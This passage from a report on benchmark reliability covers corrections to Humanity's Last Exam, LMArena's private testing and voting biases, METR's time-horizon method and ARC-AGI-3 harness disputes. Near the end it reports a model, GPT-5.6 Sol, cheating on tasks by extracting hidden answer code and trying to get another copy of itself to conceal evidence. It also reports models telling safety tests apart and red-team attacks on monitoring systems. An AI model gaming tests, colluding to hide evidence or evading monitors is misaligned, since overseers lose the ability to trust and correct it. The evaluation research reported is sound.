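- 689 remained uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise to settle them.

Outside experts first judged each question and answer, several leading models each attempted the question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections for questions that seemed fixable. Another version of *HLE-Verified* lists 641 sound and 1,170 corrected questions, so the team evidently changed its mind about some questions.

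Many corrections affected only the written explanation, which is not used in scoring, so these numbers do not mean that 73 percent of the exam has wrong answers. The team made corrections only in maths, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and left most engineering and humanities questions in the uncertain group.

One correction concerns speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question asks how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because small numerical differences arise when the computer runs the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the formula gives:

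r = min(1, P_target / P_draft) = 1

P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the two models give to the same word. An engineer who has run this check on real hardware might well defend the original answer. Some of the 1,143 corrections could probably be disputed in the same way.

The table gives the percentage of text-only questions that each of seven models answered correctly before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions where the team changed the question itself or its answer.

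| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

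Every model gained between 8 and 12 points overall, and the order stayed the same. The gaps did change. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points to 5. Alibaba makes Qwen3-Max, but its gain was about average, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it. (Its original scores match those of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly in both columns, which may be a copying mistake.)

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect a score. If nothing else changed, a model's overall gain equals its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which would make them 26 percent of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives 26 percent for four other models, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two. All of these are well above the organisers' 15.4 percent.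 Some changes only fixed notation, but the 689 uncertain questions must contain some errors too.

The team judged 38.2 percent of answers wrong among the biology and medicine questions outside the sound group. If these subjects had an average share of sound questions, that implies about 28 percent of all their answers are wrong, very close to FutureHouse's figure.

Once corrected, the changed questions were easier than the others. GPT-5.2 got 52 percent of them right and about 40 percent of the rest, while Grok got 43 and 24 percent. The filter would produce this gap. Some fairly easy questions got into the exam because their answer keys were wrong, and models' answers to them counted as correct once the keys were fixed.

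The gain could have other explanations. The team saw the models' answers while checking, so it may have moved some keys toward the answers models tend to give, which would raise scores whether or not the new keys are right. "The rest" also still includes the uncertain questions, which probably lower its scores. Specialists could determine how much of the gain is real by solving the corrected questions without seeing either key.

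Wrong answer keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE must rate their confidence in each answer, and the organisers treat a large gap between confidence and accuracy as a sign of hallucination. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures this gap, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of the confident answers previously marked wrong were correct. Across all the text-only questions, the error fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence remained.

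### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers' own updated version is HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs writes that the organisers spent the past year cleaning it with internal checks and feedback from outside experts, and that the Center for AI Safety released the latest edition on 17 September 2026. The announcement does not give the number of corrections. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their hidden set. Corrections usually raise scores and harder questions lower them, so comparing scores on the old and new versions would not show how much the cleaning affected scores.

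HLE-Diamond, which replaced the original exam in the Artificial Analysis index, has 1,000 questions, half labelled as reasoning and half as knowledge. Because it has fewer questions than the original, the margin of error for a model that gets half of them right grows from about 2 percentage points to 3. This loss of precision is worthwhile if the smaller set has far fewer wrong answer keys, but the company's overview of the index gives no error rate, so users have to trust that it does.

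The original exam still works as a rough measure. The best score is 54.8 percent on Scale Labs' leaderboard and was 55.5 percent on Artificial Analysis's in August. If between 15 and 26 percent of the questions are faulty, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 75 to 85 percent. Models have not reached that limit, but faulty questions already lower the best scores by several points. The leaderboard's margins of error, about 2 points either way, don't account for this effect.

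### Counting errors before and after

Of the benchmarks so far, HLE comes closest to a direct test of whether public input reduces item errors. The bounty clearly meets the first of the four grades of evidence, because the organisers changed the exam in response to reports. It probably also reduced errors, since they removed the ones they confirmed. But it doesn't meet the second grade, because the organisers published neither the number of errors removed nor an error rate measured in the same way on both versions. The 15.4 percent estimate comes from audits before release, and the later figures of 18 and 29 percent cover only some subjects and follow different rules.

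*HLE-Verified* comes closer to the second grade, but the same people counted the errors, corrected them and certified the result. They were hired experts and company staff, so their work supports paying for a full check more than it supports inviting the public to report errors.

The missing comparison would be fairly cheap to run. Someone could mix 300 questions from the preview version with 300 from the final version and have specialists check them without knowing which version each came from. The difference in error rates would show the effect of the spring 2025 clean-up. To isolate the bounty's effect, the organisers would also have to publish which questions they removed because of reports. A third sample, from HLE-Rolling, would show whether another year of feedback helped.

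### Whether the exam measures expertise

A score of 55 percent would be hard to interpret even if the answer key had no errors. The organisers describe a marked gap between the models and "the expert human frontier", but their results tables contain only models' scores. No one knows enough chemistry, Biblical Hebrew and category theory to do well on the whole exam, so a fairer comparison would give the questions in each field to specialists and to equally educated people from other fields. If the specialists did much better, that would be decent evidence that the questions measure expertise, but otherwise the exam might mostly measure knowledge of obscure facts.

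Reviewers had to reject questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, because a program could not grade them reliably. They could accept a handful of riddles and questions about film and television. More importantly, the filter removed everything that the models of late 2024 could already answer. A doctor's expertise consists largely of common knowledge applied well, and the filter would have removed most questions about that. HLE therefore samples what those models lacked, which only partly overlaps with expertise.

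Phan and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not on its own suggest that a model can do research independently. The preprint calls HLE the "final" academic benchmark of its kind. The description in *Nature* leaves out the word "final", which brings the claim closer to the evidence, but neither version tests whether models with higher scores are more useful to working scientists.

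The bounty could not have helped with any of this because it paid for major errors in particular questions and answers. A historian who thought the exam neglected historical judgement had no such error to report. People could have raised that kind of objection if the organisers had published their selection rules for comment before collecting questions.

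## LMArena: ranking models by public votes

Members of the public grade the models on LMArena. The site has no answer key or fixed set of questions, so it isn't strictly a benchmark, but companies and journalists quote its rankings as if it were. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, and has since become a company, now called Arena. In January, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

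### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how LMArena collects votes. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels only as A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names.

Simply averaging each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength π:

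P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models can get comparable ratings without ever meeting, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The leaderboard converts strengths into ratings R on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

For a 100-point gap this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win 64 percent of the votes that pick a winner. Gaps at the top are much smaller. Claude Fable 5 led in early September with 1507 points and Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. With that 18-point gap, Fable would win about 53 percent of such votes against Kimi.

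### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these contests, or battles, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

Their main objection was to private testing. LMArena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names. Developers see the scores but don't have to publish them, so they can test many variants and release the one that did best. To identify the developers doing this, the team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 variants from Meta on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic groups had none. The counts are approximate because a model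 can be wrong about its maker, and Meta's may be unusually high because it was about to launch a model.

Private testing is a form of developer access, as OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems was, and it can raise a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating and get the same number of votes. Each measured rating is the true one plus a random error with standard error s. The chance that one variant scores below the true rating plus z × s is Φ(z), the normal distribution function, so the chance that all 27 do is

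P(best score < true rating + z × s) = Φ(z)²⁷

For z = 1.95, Φ(z) is about 0.974, and 0.974²⁷ is about 0.5. So the best score is at least 1.95 standard errors too high about half the time, and 2.0 standard errors too high on average.

For a model that meets opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 27 would therefore look about 22 points better than it is after 1,000 votes each, and about 13 points better after 3,000. In September 2026, 18 points separated first place from twelfth.

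Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of plus or minus about 20 points, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. A developer could still have published only the higher score.

### Unequal access to votes

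Developers also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. The shares differ partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka's. LMArena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

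The data could help a developer because visitors submit some prompts more than once. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate the benefit, the team trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from LMArena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and had GPT-4o choose between the copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

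| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU's academic questions fell slightly. The model had apparently learned to give answers that win on this kind of prompt, without learning more about academic subjects.

### The operators' reply

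LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers, promised some changes and disputed most of the findings.

LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies entered more variants because they built more models. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

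LMArena also objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of the site's battles, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because they define open models differently. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9 percent for fully open-source models alone. Adding their 29.7 percent for open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's number. LMArena said its sampling was uneven because it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

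It dismissed the training experiment because ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes. This does limit the result, but ArenaHard rankings match the live site's very closely, so some of the gain would probably carry over to the live site.

The most important disagreement was over how much private testing can raise a rating. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ from each other, which the researchers had chosen. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a better variant from picking a lucky one. LMArena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives 14,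 so LMArena's figure is plausible.

LMArena is also right that the advantage from luck shrinks as a model gets more votes. If the best of 27 variants starts with 3,000 votes and gets another 24,000 after its release, its 13-point bonus falls to between one and two points. LMArena pointed out that the two entries of the same Cohere model had overlapping margins of error, but that doesn't answer the objection that a developer can choose between two results that differ by chance.

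The note calls helping developers find their best variant "part of a benchmark's job". This assumes that the variant visitors like most is the best one, and new votes can't correct the ranking if it isn't. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters. LMArena said at the time that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version of the model to the site.

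### What changed afterwards

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and successive versions of the site's policy record these changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A public list of retired models |
| July 2025 | Limits on repeated prompts, a filter for prompts that ask a model who it is, and weights to offset uneven sampling |
| September 2025 | A "preliminary" mark on models first tested in private, until they have enough new votes, and a filter for voters with abnormal patterns |
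| By April 2026 | Roughly equal chances of appearing for public models, with exceptions such as new and leading ones |
| May 2026 | Corrections for two biases in battles that start inside ordinary chats: toward the left-hand answer, and toward models from the company that wrote the earlier answers |

The preliminary mark goes further than LMArena's original promise, which covered only cases with more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also deals with part of the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

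Arena did not adopt the researchers' most urgent recommendation, which was to publish the score of every variant tested. It also did not adopt their proposed cap on the number of variants tested at a time, which they suggested setting at three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw a model before its rating settles.

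LMArena has become less open about its data. In mid-2025, it promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July. In the September version (LMArena, 2025) and the current one, it promises only "a fraction" of the data. Outsiders have more reason to want the full record now that Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue from this business had reached $100 million by June.

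### Style, length and flattery

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, and publishes its data. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of the site's votes by adding features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer had 11 percent better odds of winning, even after they allowed for length, vocabulary and which models wrote the two answers. That would raise a 50 percent chance of winning to 53 percent. A more varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect.

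Small effects like these together change the rankings when ratings are close. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking did not clearly match outside benchmarks any better. The adjustment penalises longer answers whether they are padded or more complete, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

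The evidence that voters prefer longer answers varies by setting. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller project than LMArena, the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. In *SocialArena* (2026), where voters followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, it won only 51 percent. Requiring reasons may have reduced the preference for length. But the answers were short pieces of role-play, and half the pairs differed by three tokens (word fragments) or fewer, so length had little chance to affect the votes.

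*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and that the reward models developers use to train chatbots on human preferences favor such answers about as much. The models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did, so replacing human voters with automated judges could make some of these biases worse. The operators of the French site acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

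The best test of whether voters recognise quality would be to have specialists judge the same pairs of answers without seeing the votes. Recent studies mostly compare models' ratings with their benchmark scores instead. In *RSI Arena* the correlation was 0.73, but with only ten models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The two benchmarks whose scores best matched the votes both use a language model to judge chat answers, so they may favour the same kinds of answers as the voters.

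Votes rank models fairly consistently over time. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million LMArena votes on models that never changed. In 14 pairs of models that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent, probably because people had come to expect more. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

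### What more voters can fix

More votes reduce sampling noise. Suppose specialists would judge two models equally good, but model B uses more attractive formatting and wins 55 percent of the votes. After 1,000 votes between them, B leads by 35 rating points, with a margin of error of 22 points. After 100,000 votes, the lead is still 35 points, but the margin of error is 2. The extra votes measure visitors' preferences more precisely, but they don't narrow the gap between preference and quality.

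For some purposes that gap is small. People choosing a chatbot for conversation mostly want answers they like, and votes measure that almost directly. The gap is larger for medical questions, because the people asking often can't tell which answer is right.

Adding more visitors of the same kind doesn't widen the range of questions asked. The site's users are disproportionately software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Since November 2025, Arena has also published an expert ranking based on the hardest 5.5 percent of prompts. This ranking changes which prompts count, but the person who wrote the prompt still usually judges the answers.

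LMArena's visitors vote on models, but they can't use those votes to object to the site's rules. The company decides which models are paired, which votes to discard and which scores a developer may keep private. It invites feedback by email and on GitHub, but the best-documented challenge to its rules came from researchers at Cohere, a competing model developer. They asked about uneven sampling in November 2024, learned during those talks that some developers were privately testing several variants, and then spent months gathering evidence. If LMArena had published its testing rules as a draft for comment, rival developers could have raised the same objection before the first private tests, though few ordinary visitors would have had a reason to read the draft.

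## METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3: independent evaluators and outside criticism

Unlike Arena, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation are nonprofits. They test other organisations' models and have none of their own. METR measures how long a task a model can handle, and forecasters use its results to predict when AI will automate software work. ARC Prize makes ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that OpenAI cited when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Critics have found weaknesses in both measures.

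### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. METR now uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

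1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
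3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

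Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, and a slope of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results for it. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 70 percent of attempts at three-hour tasks and 40 percent at 24-hour tasks. METR calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time by multiplying the time horizon h by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope, which gives about 1 hour 10 minutes.

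The time horizon describes task difficulty, and a model usually takes much less time than a person on the tasks it completes. A model's odds of success at the 50 percent horizon also vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

METR's time horizon measure is least certain for the best models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. But METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than for the earlier 14, and the other 26 times are estimates.

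Alexander Barry examined the effect of such choices for METR (2026) in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*. He compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours might therefore take 4 hours or 64. The tasks listed as longest are partly those whose lengths METR happened to overestimate, so the errors don't simply cancel out. Barry's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40 percent, although he warns readers not to rely on the exact figure.

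A few tasks can also change the result. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and when Barry left those out, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Contamination is one possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere.

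Even a precise time horizon would apply only to work like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading a screen. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

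### Three results for one model

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the results in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness, and Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

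| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row extends to more than five working years. Counting the attempts as failures is right if Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly but too harsh if it could have and took the easier route, and the results alone don't show which is true.

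METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Its independent evaluation therefore had to rely partly on the developer's own results.

### The correction of 3 March 2026

METR's statistical mistake was in step 3, where a program fits the curve. The program should choose the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes:

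maximise 10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

Statisticians often use a penalty like this, called regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. Here it made every curve flatter than the data justified. To take invented numbers, suppose a strong model succeeds on 80 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks, and the curve has to pass through that point. The model's time horizon is then 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the curve's slope. A slope of 0.60 gives 10.1 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.55, the time horizon becomes 12.4 hours, so removing the penalty would lower it by 19 percent.

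METR's correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. The penalty had also made weak models' time horizons too short, so it exaggerated the progress between old and new models. METR fixed the problem by changing the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

In its dated log and Barry's explanation, METR doesn't credit an outsider with finding the mistake or give the date when anyone noticed it, so it is unclear how quickly METR responded. METR made the correction 11 days after publishing its result for Opus 4.6, then the top model, and published Barry's explanation 17 days after that. The mistake had apparently been in the method since the original March 2025 paper. If so, it lasted about a year, even though METR's data and analysis code were public.

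Barry looked for other problems of this kind and found that a model's time horizon can fall when the model does better. When he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, much as the penalty did. METR still uses the logistic curve, but Barry also tried a range of others, including one that Gus Hamilton had already fitted to METR's data. For Opus 4.6, the highest of the resulting time horizons was about 1.5 times the lowest.

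### What the critics changed

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range that covered most of that year's progress. It argued that because the topic of each task was public, a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Publishing these details let outsiders criticize the small sample but also made the test easier to game.

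A contributor to METR's largest task set wrote *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. One of the METR paper's authors replied that the team had made about "the fewest tasks we could to get acceptable error bars", because good tasks are expensive. The writer of a critical article in the newsletter Transformer went further, arguing in the comments that the data are too noisy to support any detailed conclusion about progress.

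Kwa argues in defence that the trend matters more than any one model's time horizon. In the original paper, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If GPT-2's time horizon was three seconds, it took 12.6 doublings to reach Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. A twofold error in the latest figure would add or remove one doubling, changing the long-run pace by about 8 percent.

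That defence is weaker for short periods. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the time horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 is half that, the horizon doubled only 1.4 times, and progress in 2025 was about 40 percent slower than it appeared. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a similar warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. This matters to forecasters because, as Kwa notes, different assumptions about how time horizon growth speeds up can move one widely used model's predicted date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

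A month after the LessWrong post, METR revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing the definitions or human times of 53 others. It removed or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, about a third, usually because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on, or their scoring was faulty. OpenAI found the same kinds of error in SWE-bench Verified. After the revision, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

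The larger set of tasks partly addresses the complaint about small samples, but METR did not attribute the revision to critics in its announcement. Kwa had also described the shortage of long tasks as a growing problem. So there is no clear case of a published critique changing METR's method, although METR staff replied to critics and tested some alternatives. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the new set as nearly saturated.

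Outsiders can recalculate the time horizons from the public data, but they cannot read the 85 percent of tasks that are private, so their criticism has focused on sample sizes and fitted curves. METR acknowledges that it updated the task set without rigid selection criteria, so advice on coverage could be useful. It could get that advice without releasing the private tasks by publishing draft criteria for which tasks belong and asking software engineers whether the criteria reflect real work.

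### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

METR also switched harnesses in January 2026. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell only slightly, from 289 to 270 minutes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The choice of harness affects ARC-AGI-3 scores far more.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize also had people play the games and recorded how many actions they took, which gives the benchmark a human baseline that Humanity's Last Exam lacks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

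When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.37 percent among leading models. After a rescoring in April, the best score was 0.50 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place. Both models could still barely play, so the rescoring did not change the conclusion.

In July OpenAI objected to the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one step to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

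By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's objection had some influence. Both cases below use GPT-6 Astra.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can carry forward | Notes it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning, and a condensed record of long conversations |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
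| Cost of the run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

The main argument for the standard harness is that if every model uses the same software, differences in score come from the models. Astra's 99.9 percent circulated widely next to Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

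The main argument for the adapter is that the standard harness may be testing the wrong thing. The benchmark is meant to measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. A person playing one remembers what they were just thinking, but a model on the standard harness has only the notes it kept. The results give this argument some support. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what the model could retain.

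A defender of the standard harness could reply that deciding what to write down is part of learning. A company could also tune its own memory features to a benchmark, and ARC Prize would then be measuring how well the company had tuned them. The standard score is better for judging which company's model is stronger under equal conditions, while the adapter score is better for judging whether a complete AI system can learn the games as well as a person can, provided that other companies' models also get to use their own memory features.

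If they do, the benchmark may already be saturated. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have scored 99.95 percent with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 percent. ARC Prize or someone else would need to repeat the test on private games to confirm this.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a harness that raised its scores, but it made a technical argument that ARC Prize could test, and readers now have both results. OpenAI's release page is less helpful. It quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested", which may well be true, but the page's summary gives only the higher score, so a reader could think he was endorsing that score as the standard one.

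### Access to the laboratories

METR has no product that benefits from a high score, and it was free to lower its own published figures and to call its measurement of Sol unreliable. But it depends on AI companies for early access to models. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. As conditions of this access, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR had accepted the same terms for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

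METR writes that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only to protect confidential information, and that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it says the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

More access would help with a problem that no test before release can solve. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed them. But if a later model has fewer such incidents, it may have improved or learned to hide them. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which. Ordinary safety tests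 may also become less informative, because a study of 55 tests listed in METR's *Notes* found that recent models are increasingly able to tell safety tests from capability tests.

Companies have started to allow some of this access. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses in monitoring rather than errors in a benchmark, but they are good evidence that outsiders with access can find faults a company's own staff have missed.

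In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Much of the debate since then has been about the terms of that access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that it produces useful results. In a July post, METR had already set out which questions an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer, what access investigators would need and how they should share their findings.

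Evaluators with this kind of access can find things that no public commenter could, but they are few, and confidentiality stops others from checking their work. The contracts contain no test items or trade secrets, so companies could publish drafts and invite comment. One proposal would be to let evaluators publish any conclusion about risk and limit the company's review to confidential details. METR says OpenAI already works this way in practice, but a contract would make the arrangement enforceable.

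## NIST's benchmark guidance and the EU Code of Practice: formal public comment

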